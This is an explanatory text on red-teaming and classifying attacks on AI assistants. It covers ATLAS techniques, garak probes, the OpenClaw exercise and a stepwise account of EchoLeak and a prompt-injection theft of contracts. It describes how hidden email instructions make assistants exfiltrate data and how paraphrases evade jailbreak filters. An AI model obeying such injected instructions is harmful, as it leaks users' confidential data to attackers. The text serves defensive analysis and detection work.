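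Control runs are also necessary. Some should ask for the forbidden result without using an attack technique, and others should contain ordinary mail with no hidden instructions. The runs with ordinary mail show whether a defence blocks legitimate work, which attack tests can't show because an assistant that refuses to send anything would pass all of them.

The team should also write inputs about its own business. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that a banking chatbot needs probes about banking, and that comparing attack success rates across different applications can mislead. It adds that the rate is measured in one session and may not be reproducible, so a team should repeat the run before using the rate as a baseline.

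Some risks need different measurements. Iyer and colleagues examine the cell for service disruption by instructional attacks. They sort its 13 leaves into three groups, collect published results for each, and work out what a test would have to record. One attack, OverThink, makes models use up to 46 times as many tokens while the answers stay correct. A detector that looks for harmful text would pass all of those answers, so the test has to record tokens, delay and cost as well as correctness.

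### A filter that passes 17 probes

A fixed test set measures how a system handles the particular inputs it contains. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tried to measure how much the wording of such inputs matters. Maiorano built four simulated chatbots with different defences and sent them 17 probes from five categories of OWASP's 2025 list. One chatbot's only defence was a filter that refused messages matching a few patterns typical of well-known jailbreaks. That filter eliminated all findings for prompt injection and system prompt leakage, so a team could have reported both categories as covered.

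Maiorano then used a larger set of 60 inputs. The filter blocked 4 of the 20 inputs for prompt injection and 2 of the 8 for system prompt leakage. A language model then rewrote each input five times, keeping the intent but changing the words. The filter blocked 5 of the 100 rewritten inputs for prompt injection and none of the 40 for system prompt leakage.

Most of the apparent protection against prompt injection therefore disappeared when the test set grew, and paraphrasing then removed most of what remained.

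The exact percentages are uncertain. For 4 blocked out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8 to 42 percent. The significance tests assume the 100 paraphrases are independent, but each original produced five of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.04 suggests. Maiorano checked whether the paraphrases kept the attack's intent in only 15 of 300 cases. Still, the direction of the result is believable, because a filter for known phrases is likely to miss new ones.

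Two of the study's other conclusions have less support. Maiorano reports that spending limits resist paraphrasing. But when the tester sent requests slowly enough to avoid the rate limit, the chatbot with spending limits blocked none of the originals or paraphrases, so there was no protection for paraphrasing to weaken. An earlier run had shown blocking rates of 98 to 100 percent only because the tester was sending more than five requests a second. The same rate limit made disclosure of sensitive information look covered in the first experiment, because it cut off the probes before they finished.

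Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the filter and found the same blocking rates as with the filter alone. Maiorano concludes that the model's safety training added no measurable protection. However, the test counted an input as blocked only if the answer contained the filter's own refusal phrase or the server returned certain error codes. If Gemini had refused in different words, the test would have recorded a successful attack.

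This kind of test could not cover the other five OWASP categories. A prompt sent to a simulated chatbot can't reveal a compromised supplier or poisoned training data, and faults in output handling appear only in the program that receives the output. A company that ran every prompt in a catalogue would still have to check for these risks in other ways.

### Ageing, counting and consequences

Catalogues become outdated because developers fix the failures that testers publish, and attackers find new ones. In NVIDIA's list, 14 of the 19 probes in the family named after DAN, an early role-play jailbreak, have the lowest priority. garak uses that level for probes that are duplicated, outdated, unstable or not really attacks. Iyer and colleagues collected papers until 10 April 2026 and counted 357 claims of new attacks in those from that year. Some of these may be old attacks with new names, but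 a catalogue from December 2025 would contain few of the attacks that are new.

Scores can also become outdated. garak's *Calibration* explains that the program compares a model's pass rate with those of a selection of other models. A model that hasn't changed can therefore look worse when the others improve. Anyone comparing two reports needs to know which catalogue version and comparison group each one used, as well as the scores.

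Generated tests can slow this ageing. Srivastava and colleagues cite ASTRAL, a tool that generates new test inputs and found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets did. But results are harder to compare when two systems are tested on different inputs. A team can use a fixed set to check for old failures after each change and a generated set to look for new ones.

Publishers can advertise a longer catalogue, so they have a reason to add entries. Augustus (2026), another scanner, advertises more than 210 attacks at the top of its description. Such totals depend heavily on how the publisher splits its entries. NVIDIA's list has 20 probes in the encoding family, one for each way of disguising text. Separate probes are useful if a filter can read Base64 but not Morse code. But if a mail assistant follows an attacker's instructions in plain English, all 20 may reveal the same flaw,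 and restricting the assistant's permission to send mail would do more than blocking all 20 encodings.

The number of successful probes is also a poor measure of damage. garak's developers point out that a model's willingness to write malicious code matters more if the surrounding system will run it, and they treat rude output as a matter of content safety, not security. They offer a single overall score, but garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes it as a rough estimate. An assistant that fails a single probe by sending out a contract has a much more serious problem than one that fails 40 by producing insults, which may cause the company some embarrassment. The test result alone also won't show which other files the attacker could have reached after getting the contract.

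## Investigating and detecting attacks with an attack-chain matrix

The company's incident responders start with the missing contracts and a log of an email that the mail assistant sent to an outside address. They have to work backwards to find out how the attacker got in, and forwards to find out whether anything the attacker left is still in place. An attack-chain matrix helps with both because it is organized by the attacker's successive aims.

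### From a chain of stages to a matrix

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the defence company Lockheed Martin, described computer intrusions as a seven-stage *kill chain* in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a harmful file (weaponisation), sends it (delivery), gets it to run (exploitation), installs software that stays on the system (installation), controls it from outside (command and control), and then does what they came to do (actions on objectives). The attacker has to complete the whole chain, so a defender can stop the attack at any stage.

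A company can detect an attack by catching any one of its steps, so several mediocre defences are more useful than they look. If the company has a 30 percent chance of catching each of five steps, and the chances are independent, it catches the attack with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. In practice, the chances are rarely independent. If nobody logs what its mail assistant does, the company will probably miss most of the steps.

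A stage such as "exploitation" is too broad to help anyone decide what to look for in a log. MITRE's ATT&CK turns the stages into tactics and lists the techniques that attackers have used for each. MITRE (2026) describes it as grounded in real-world observations. Version 20, from October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Analysts can also look up the procedures used by 178 groups of attackers and in 57 campaigns. Detection engineers can use its 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, which describe how to find signs of a technique in recorded data.

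ATT&CK doesn't require the attacker to follow the columns in order. An attacker who already has a password can skip several, and one who finds a second server may go back to an earlier column.

### How ATLAS adapts the columns to AI

ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK and the other two are specific to ATLAS. The table lists the tactics in the order used in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, and gives the number of techniques under each, excluding sub-techniques.

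| Tactic | The attacker's aim | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the attack | 8 |
| Resource Development | Create, buy or steal what the attack needs | 10 |
| Initial Access | Get into the system | 7 |
| AI Model Access (ATLAS only) | Gain some level of access to the model | 4 |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 6 |
| Persistence | Keep a foothold | 9 |
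| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | 4 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | 15 |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | 7 |
| Discovery | Learn about the system from inside | 9 |
| Lateral Movement | Reach other systems or components | 3 |
| Collection | Gather the data the attacker wants | 4 |
| AI Attack Staging (ATLAS only) | Tailor the attack to the target model | 6 |
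| Command and Control | Communicate with systems already compromised | 4 |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | 6 |
| Impact | Disrupt, manipulate or destroy | 9 |

The numbers add up to 111, although the release has only 101 techniques, because eight appear under more than one tactic. AI Agent Tool Invocation, for example, appears under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement. The analyst chooses among these tactics based on why the attacker used the tool in this case.

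The two extra tactics cover activities that an ordinary network intrusion doesn't involve. AI Model Access records the attacker's level of access to the model, as attacker-model taxonomies do. AI Attack Staging includes training a substitute model and working out an attack on it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this on their own computers, which makes it hard to prevent. Work done there also leaves no trace in the victim's logs, so a responder may have to infer that it happened.

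### One technique, field by field

The ATLAS entry for prompt injection shows what a record contains. The maturity levels and the case study come from PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS records.

| Field | LLM Prompt Injection |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0051 |
| Parent tactic | Execution (AML.TA0005) |
| Sub-techniques | Direct (AML.T0051.000), Indirect (AML.T0051.001), Triggered (AML.T0051.002) |
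| Mitigations | Several, including logging of the AI system's activity (AML.M0024) and validation in agent workflows (AML.M0033) |
| Maturity | Realized for the technique as a whole, Demonstrated for Indirect |
| A linked case study | OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection, under Indirect |

MITRE places prompt injection under Execution, a tactic it defines as running malicious code. No code runs when an assistant follows an instruction in an email, but the classification makes sense if one treats the instruction as a program and the model as the machine that runs it. An analyst who takes the definition literally could easily look for prompt injection under Initial Access instead.

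The sub-techniques overlap too. In MITRE's terms, *Direct* covers an attacker who types the prompt as a user of the model, and *Indirect* has its usual meaning of a prompt placed in content the model reads. *Triggered* covers an injection set off by a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. The stranger's email is Indirect, but it could also count as Triggered because it took effect only when the employee asked for a summary. An analyst can avoid a dispute by recording both labels, since one describes how the prompt reached the model and the other describes when it took effect.

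The maturity field records how strong the evidence for a technique is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- *Feasible*: researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting;
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise (a mock attack by testers) or a demonstration on a realistic AI system;
- *Realized*: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A technique can have a higher level than some of its sub-techniques. For example, searching technical publications for clues about a target is Demonstrated, but one of its sub-techniques, searching journals and conference papers, is only Feasible. So prompt injection's Realized level doesn't mean that criminals have used every form of it. The level also doesn't measure how often a technique is used or how much damage it does, since one real incident is enough for Realized, even if it did no harm.

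### What the agent entries changed

ATLAS grew slowly at first. Its launch data from June 2021 had 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Data version 5.0.0, in September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, two months later. Release 2026.07 has 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, so the number of techniques has risen by about half since version 5.0.0, in less than a year. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes monthly.

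Much of the growth concerns agents. Version 5.0.0 added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all for agents and the data they use. They include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, and sending data out through those tools. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name better fits the attack on the mail assistant, whose sending tool worked as designed and was not compromised. An analyst who used the old name would have pointed the developers at the wrong part.

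The first update of 2026 added five more agent techniques, which Zenity, a company that sells agent security, describes in a blog post:

- using an AI service's own interface as a hidden control channel (AML.T0096);
- searching an agent's tools for passwords and keys (AML.T0098);
- planting false or malicious data where an agent's tools will find it (AML.T0099);
- luring an agent that browses the web into clicking or copying something harmful (AML.T0100);
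- destroying data with an agent's tools (AML.T0101).

Before these additions, an investigator could record that an attacker had manipulated the model but had few precise terms for what the agent did next. The new entries cover those later steps, which usually cause the damage.

The increase partly reflects who offered to write entries, so it doesn't measure growth in attacks. Zenity helped write the agent entries in both updates, and a company with a different product might have added entries to another column.

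### The stolen contracts, step by step

With the current matrix, the responders can describe the theft in five rows.

| What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| A message with hidden instructions reaches the mailbox | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
| The assistant reads the message and obeys it | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
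| The assistant searches the mailbox with its own tool | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |
| It retrieves recent contracts | Collection | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0085.001) |
| It sends them to an outside address | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |

Responders can also use the empty columns to decide what to check next. Under Persistence, they should check whether the stranger's message is still in the mailbox, where the assistant could read it again. Under Credential Access, they should check whether any of the messages the assistant opened contained passwords. If a column stays empty, they should record whether they looked and found nothing or had no logs to look at, because only the first suggests that the attacker didn't use that tactic.

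The rows also show a detection engineer what to log. The assistant reads outsiders' mail and sends messages all day, so none of the five events is suspicious alone, but the sequence is. A rule could raise an alarm when the assistant, within a single task, reads a message from outside, opens a contract, and writes to an address it has never used before. The engineer has to add that order and time limit because the matrix lists techniques separately.

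Defenders have less ready-made help for this than for older attacks. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, links attacks to defences through the files, processes and other digital objects that both affect. Its page for prompt injection doesn't list any such objects yet.

Teams often colour in the techniques for which they have a detection rule and call the result a heatmap. A coloured cell means that at least one rule exists, but the rule may catch only one way of carrying out the technique. For the mail assistant, a rule that looks for one known phrase in incoming mail would colour the cell for indirect prompt injection, even though a paraphrase would get past it. The *Blog Posts* page of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes a project, Summiting the Pyramid, that measures the depth and quality of detection instead.

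### OpenClaw and the search for chokepoints

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. In February 2026, MITRE investigated incidents involving it. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) outlines the method. The team mapped the behaviour in each incident to ATLAS, drew the flow of each attack, and looked for *chokepoints*, meaning techniques that attackers rely on.

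ATLAS has a case study of one OpenClaw attack, dated six days before Sundar's announcement. It was an exercise by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer and not a crime. The attack goes through the matrix as follows:

1. The researchers put hidden instructions in a web page. A real attacker would be preparing resources at this point, and the victim's logs would show nothing.
2. OpenClaw reads the page and follows the instructions. This is indirect prompt injection, under Execution.
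3. OpenClaw silently runs a malicious script. The closest match is AI Agent Tool Invocation, also under Execution.
4. The attacker can now direct the agent from outside, which is Command and Control.

An analyst has to compare several flows to find a chokepoint, because every step in a single flow looks necessary. The next table compares the flows from the OpenClaw exercise and two hypothetical cases (the stolen contracts and the payment agent that saved a false bank account in its memory).

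| Technique | Stolen contracts | False bank account | OpenClaw exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Yes | No, because the message contained only false data | Yes |
| Memory poisoning | No | Yes | Not needed for the first run of the script |
| Agent uses a tool to the attacker's benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exfiltration | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Command and control | No | No | Yes |

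Only the use of a tool appears in all three, so a control at that point could stop attacks that begin differently. Two candidates that ATLAS lists for AI Agent Tool Invocation are having a person confirm each use of a tool (AML.M0029) and blocking automatic use when untrusted data is present (AML.M0030). MITRE also lists both controls against exfiltration and data destruction through tools, so either one gives some protection against three techniques.

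The choice still depends on the system. A payment agent has to act on invoices from outsiders, so a rule against using tools near untrusted data would stop it from paying anyone. The register of approved accounts suggested earlier would work better.

A technique may also look like a chokepoint either because attackers have no alternative to it or because they have found it the easiest so far. In the second case, blocking it will push them to another technique. Flows of past incidents show how often attackers used a technique, but to find out whether they need it, someone has to block it and try to attack without it. A handful of incidents with one product is also a small sample, and OpenClaw's weaknesses may not be typical of other agents.

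### Four decoy servers and 290,887 requests

Case studies describe attacks that somebody decided to publish, while a *honeypot*, a decoy server with no legitimate users, records everything sent to it. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a honeypot that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and many owners leave it open to the internet, perhaps by accident.

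Elzer and colleagues ran four decoys, none of which had a model behind it. Two used a simple version that returned fixed answers, and two used a fuller version that kept track of each visitor's session and could repeat a phrase or do basic arithmetic. They ran one of each version at a cloud provider in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network. In the 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

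| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.36% |
| Use a model | 56,063 | 19.27% |
| Download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.37% |

Most of this traffic was automated probing. More than half of the prompts were arithmetic problems, such as seven times eight, probably sent to check that a working model was there. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, or 22 percent of the total, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

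The smaller categories included more serious attempts. Some visitors tried to make the server fetch cloud credentials or private keys, and others tried to install cryptocurrency miners. Some created models with the same names as well-known ones. In 27 requests, the sender inserted text asking for a bitcoin donation, which Elzer and colleagues call "begware".

They matched the observed behaviour to 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. The exceptions were Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, which were impossible because the decoys gave visitors no real permissions to raise and no other system to reach.

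This figure is the share of ATLAS's tactics for which the decoys recorded an example, not the share of recorded behaviour that fits an ATLAS technique. Elzer and colleagues don't calculate the second share, which would require assigning each request a technique or marking it "no match", then counting the marks. Even that share could overstate ATLAS's coverage. If every request for information counts as reconnaissance, 79 percent of the traffic has a label before anyone has looked at an attack. Leaving out the routine probes and counting distinct behaviours would be more informative.

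The mapping also stops at tactics, which are much easier to match than techniques. The same behaviour often appears in several rows. Elzer and colleagues, for example, list attempts to reach files through manipulated paths under Execution, Discovery and Collection. All three placements are reasonable, but the repetition makes the coverage look broader than the variety of attacks. ATLAS also has no separate label for scans without harmful intent. Security researchers and search engines such as Shodan scan the internet for open servers, and their requests look like reconnaissance.

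Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection. The decoys didn't read web pages or email, so an attacker had nowhere to hide instructions. The study is good evidence about attacks on open model servers, but it can't show how often people attack assistants like the one in the mail case.

Elzer and colleagues call one tactic "AI Attack Adaptation", while release 2026.07 has "AI Attack Staging". MITRE may have renamed it in a later release. Because releases are monthly, a report should identify the one it used so that readers can compare its results with older records.

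### A shorter chain for language models

Schneier, Nassi and colleagues (2026) return to a single chain in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all name for multi-step attacks. They treat the malicious input as a new kind of malware, *promptware*, and divide an attack into seven stages. The last column shows where similar behaviour appears in ATLAS.

| Promptware stage | Typical method | ATLAS tactic |
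|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Prompt injection | Execution |
| Privilege escalation | Jailbreak | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion |
| Reconnaissance | Getting the model to reveal its tools and data | Discovery |
| Persistence | Poisoned memory or stored documents | Persistence |
| Command and control | Fetching new instructions from the attacker | Command and Control |
| Lateral movement | Spreading to other users or systems | Lateral Movement, Persistence |
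| Actions on objective | Theft, fraud or other damage | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |

The promptware chain is easier to explain than a matrix with 101 techniques. It also shows that an injected prompt is usually the start of an attack, so a company that fails to block the prompt still has several chances to limit the damage.

However, the same words mean different things in the two schemes. Reconnaissance comes before entry in ATLAS and after it in the promptware chain, because a language model can describe its surroundings to the attacker once it has started following the attacker's instructions. Initial access is the injection itself in the promptware chain, while ATLAS separates the arrival of the text from the model acting on it. If two teams report that they stopped an attack at "initial access", but one uses the promptware chain and the other uses ATLAS, they may have stopped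 it at different points.

Real attacks also skip stages. The stranger didn't need a jailbreak, because the assistant already had permission to read and send mail, and he didn't need persistence or outside control once he had the contracts. The theft is little more than initial access followed by actions on objective, so the chain adds little to a plain description of it.

The promptware chain is also narrower in scope, because promptware works through what a model reads after deployment. The chain has no obvious place for a poisoned training set, a stolen copy of a model, or many of the server attacks that Elzer and colleagues recorded. A company that runs only a chatbot or mail assistant could start with the promptware chain when training staff, but its responders would still need ATLAS, or ATT&CK for the steps that don't involve AI.

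### Three criticisms, checked against the July release

Critics' complaint that ATLAS depends on documented attacks is only partly true of the current matrix if "documented" means real incidents, because the Feasible level admits techniques that have worked only in research. But somebody still has to discover and describe a technique before MITRE can add it. According to Zenity, the AI Service API technique was inspired by SesameOp, a real backdoor that hid its commands in traffic to an OpenAI service. A responder who encountered the same method before MITRE added this technique would have found no exact label for it.

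Monthly releases and MITRE's new Rapid Response Report for major incidents shorten this delay but can't remove it. Investigators need to be able to write "no matching technique" in a record. Otherwise they will choose the nearest existing label, and the record won't show that the method was new.

The second complaint, that ATLAS doesn't rank techniques, is mostly right. The numbers in its identifiers don't indicate importance, and its records have no field for severity or likelihood. Cunningham and Dotter present the maturity filter as a way to prioritise. It does help a team separate attacks that criminals have used from laboratory results, but it doesn't help them decide which of two Realized techniques to deal with first. The "likeliest" techniques in the OpenClaw investigation are closer to a ranking, but they apply to only one group of incidents.

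Other publishers add their own rankings. PromptRiskDB gives prompt injection in general a priority score of 118 and indirect prompt injection a score of 156, although the maturity levels it lists show weaker evidence for the indirect form. The higher priority may still be sensible, since future damage matters too. But a reader who sees these scores beside ATLAS identifiers could easily mistake them for MITRE's judgement.

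The third complaint is that ATLAS covers movement between agents poorly. This complaint was stronger in September 2025, when ATLAS had 15 tactics. MITRE's entry for Lateral Movement dates from 27 October 2025, and it now describes agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary users. The tactic still has only three techniques, the fewest of any tactic: phishing, the reuse of stolen credentials such as access tokens, and AI Agent Tool Invocation. None specifically covers one agent passing malicious instructions to another.

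Counting only the techniques under Lateral Movement slightly understates ATLAS's coverage. ATLAS also has a technique for prompts that make a model copy them into its output, which is how an injected instruction could spread from one assistant to the next. MITRE lists it under Persistence, so a responder who looks only under Lateral Movement will miss it. The criticism still holds for agents that trust each other's messages, share a memory or delegate tasks. Tool invocation covers these cases only loosely, and the responder has to explain in words which agent influenced which.

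### Who can use 178 entries

The matrix has 178 entries (101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques), but a responder rarely faces them all at once. The theft of the contracts involved only five, and the tactics narrow the search. The detail is worth having because each entry can lead to a log, a rule or a control. For example, an engineer can infer from "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" that outgoing addresses should be recorded, but not from "Prompt injection" alone.

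Shared labels also let responders learn from other companies. MITRE publishes ATLAS in formats that security software can read, so a team can load a new release into its own tools and search old cases for the same technique. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, found that without a shared vocabulary in design reviews, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

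An executive, by contrast, has to compare all the incidents and decide where to spend money. If a company has 30 incidents in a year and each involves five techniques, its analysts produce 150 labels for 178 entries. That averages less than one label per entry, so nearly every change in an entry's count from one year to the next would be due to chance. Grouping the labels by tactic gives larger numbers, but a finance director can't learn from "nine cases of Collection" what the company lost or what it would cost to prevent a tenth.

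Zenity's advice on talking to boards reflects this. Although the company helped write the agent techniques, it suggests that boards discuss how widely the organisation uses autonomous systems, how much authority those systems have, and where the exposure is concentrated. It also proposes measuring maturity by the percentage of relevant techniques that are monitored. This measure has the same defect as a heatmap, because a weak rule counts as much as a good one.

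The Center for Threat-Informed Defense offers Attack Flow, a tool that turns evidence from an incident into a connected diagram intended for both technical and executive audiences. In the contracts incident, the responders would keep all five steps with their identifiers and times. An executive would need to know only that an outsider's email made the assistant send out contracts and that nobody had to approve the new address. The executive would then have to decide whether an approval step is worth delaying everyone else's mail.

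## Translating a record from one scheme to another

A responder, a tester and an executive may each need the same attack described in a different scheme, so somebody has to translate the record. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test case because it closely resembles the theft of the contracts and several organisations have published labels for it. Copilot answers employees' questions using the mail and files they can open. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

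Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public sources:

1. An outsider emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot, but they read like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts misses them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions.
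3. Copilot puts confidential data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removes outside links from answers, but it misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The address is that of an image, so the employee's program tries to load it as soon as the answer appears.
5. A browser rule blocks images from unknown sites. The attacker avoids it by sending the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allows, and the data reaches the attacker's server.
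6. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it, so the employee sees at most a broken image.

Security people call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee never has to click anything, although somebody still has to ask Copilot a question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration by researchers, so its ATLAS maturity level would be Demonstrated, not Realized.

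### EchoLeak in the five kinds of scheme and in CVE and CWE

Reddy and Gujral label each step of the attack using the 2023 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications, and the attack falls into five of the list's ten categories. They label the email Prompt Injection, its retrieval Excessive Agency, the disguised link Insecure Output Handling, and the image Sensitive Information Disclosure. They label the Teams route both Insecure Output Handling and Sensitive Information Disclosure. For the instruction to hide the source, they suggest Overreliance, and perhaps Insecure Output Handling as well.

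*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists EchoLeak under a single label, as an example of Agent Goal Hijack. If an analyst counts one incident per label, EchoLeak appears as five incidents in a chart based on the first list and one in a chart based on the second.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) uses the discoverers' own name for the technique, "LLM Scope Violation", which isn't an entry in any of the schemes below.

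The table covers the five kinds of scheme, and its last row covers the CVE and CWE catalogues. "Author's own" marks a label with no published source.

| Scheme and version | Label for EchoLeak | Status | What a reader can do with it | What a reader can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list: OWASP LLM Top 10, 2023 | LLM01, LLM02, LLM06, LLM08, LLM09 | Published by Reddy and Gujral | Find the general advice for each problem | The order of the steps |
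| Risk list: OWASP Agentic Top 10, 2025 | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Published by Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Group it with other hijacked agents | Whether any data leaked |
| Architecture-level threat list: OWASP agentic threats, 1.1 | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, on the flow of outside mail into the prompt | Author's own | Choose a place for a check | Which existing filters failed |
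| Attacker-model taxonomy: NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | NISTAML.015 Indirect Prompt Injection and NISTAML.039 Compromising Connected Resources | Author's own | Specify the attacker for a test | What to look for in the logs |
| Payload catalogue: garak | `latentinjection`, with a business request as the disguise | Author's own | Write similar test inputs | How much damage the attack could do |
| Attack-chain matrix: ATLAS 2026.07 | AML.T0093, AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0085, then the tactic Exfiltration | Author's own | Decide what to log at each step | How urgent the problem is |
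| Vulnerability and weakness catalogues: CVE and CWE | CVE-2025-32711, CWE-74 | Published by Microsoft | Check that two reports concern the same flaw | That the attack began with an email |

Some of the author's own labels are open to dispute. NIST also has an entry for leaking information from user interactions (NISTAML.036), which an analyst could choose because the data left through a chat.

Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, traces EchoLeak to an architectural combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a route for sending data out. This description is more useful to an architect than T6 alone because removing any one of the three would break the attack.

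Copying labels from a similar case is risky. The mail assistant sent the contracts with its own tool, so the responders recorded Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. In EchoLeak, Copilot couldn't send email by itself, and the data left when the employee's program displayed the answer. If an analyst copied the first case's label, the developers might add a confirmation step for sending mail, which would have stopped the theft of the contracts but not EchoLeak.

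A coarse label can hide where an attack's requests come from. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search an inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's web address. On OWASP's list, ShadowLeak and EchoLeak are both prompt injections that disclose sensitive information. But the first request in EchoLeak came from the employee's program, while the request in ShadowLeak came from the service's own computers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might never record it. A detection engineer who has only the OWASP labels can't tell whether monitoring employees' computers would help.

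### What the CVE record leaves out

EchoLeak's CVE record, as reproduced in the public database GCVE (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence: an unauthorised attacker can use "Ai command injection" in Copilot to disclose information over a network. The sentence omits the email, the image and Teams. Readers can still use the CVE identifier to find fuller accounts and be sure that they concern the same flaw.

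The record also has two severity scores. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5 (high). Both agree that the attack works remotely, is easy, and requires neither an account nor action by the user. Microsoft also judged that the damage extends beyond the flawed component and that the attacker can alter some data. Under the standard scoring formula, the first judgement raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the second raises it to 9.3. The first judgement depends on whether one counts the employee's mail and files as part of Copilot. Bishop found that the 1970s flaw classes also depended on point of view.

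The weakness label is even less settled. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which tracks changes to the record, Microsoft first chose CWE-77 (command injection), then replaced it on 20 February 2026 with CWE-74, the broader class of injection flaws. The copy held by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), was last modified in August 2025 and has the old label. Anyone who combines data from the two databases could therefore count one flaw under two weaknesses.

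MITRE had already added a more specific weakness, *CWE-1427*, in November 2024. It covers products that build prompts in which the model can't distinguish users' input from developers' instructions. CWE-1427 is one level below CWE-77, so Microsoft's change moved the record further from it.

Microsoft may still have had a good reason to choose CWE-74. MITRE warns that indirect prompt injection might need a different weakness label if the main fault was trusting a third-party source. CWE-74 also covers output that a later component misinterprets, which describes the disguised link fairly well. CWE-1426, for products that don't properly validate what a generative model produces, is another candidate. EchoLeak involved several flaws, but the record has only one weakness label.

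Others have used CWE-1427 for similar flaws. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue. That record appeared four months before EchoLeak's. An even closer match to EchoLeak is a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a tool for building programming environments. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, an attacker could use a malicious code repository to replace the AI's instructions and then leak data through images. The Theia record lists CWE-1427 and CWE-829 (including functionality from an untrusted source). EchoLeak's record lists neither, so a search by weakness would not return both flaws.

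*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the latest from November 2026. A researcher who used that label to count prompt injection flaws would miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known cases. This is only one example, but it supports the idea that prompt injection did poorly in OWASP's incident data partly because databases file such cases under other headings.

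An empty field can mislead too. Microsoft had fixed the Copilot flaw before the record existed, but OpenCVE's page states that no vendor fix or workaround is currently provided, so a careless reader could conclude that Copilot is still vulnerable. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had no patch to install, and the page probably shows a standard message when it has no data on fixes.

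### Exact, broader, narrower and missing matches

A crosswalk is a published table that maps the entries of one scheme to those of another. The 2025 guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues includes two, which map its eleven types of attack to the NIST report and to ATLAS. These tables contain every kind of match that someone translating a record is likely to meet.

| Match | Example | Effect on a record |
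|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Membership inference corresponds to NISTAML.033 | An analyst can convert it in either direction |
| One-to-many | Data poisoning corresponds to five NIST entries, including clean-label and backdoor poisoning | The analyst has to return to the incident to choose |
| Many-to-one | Attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction all correspond to NISTAML.032 | The analyst can convert it easily but can't recover the original label |
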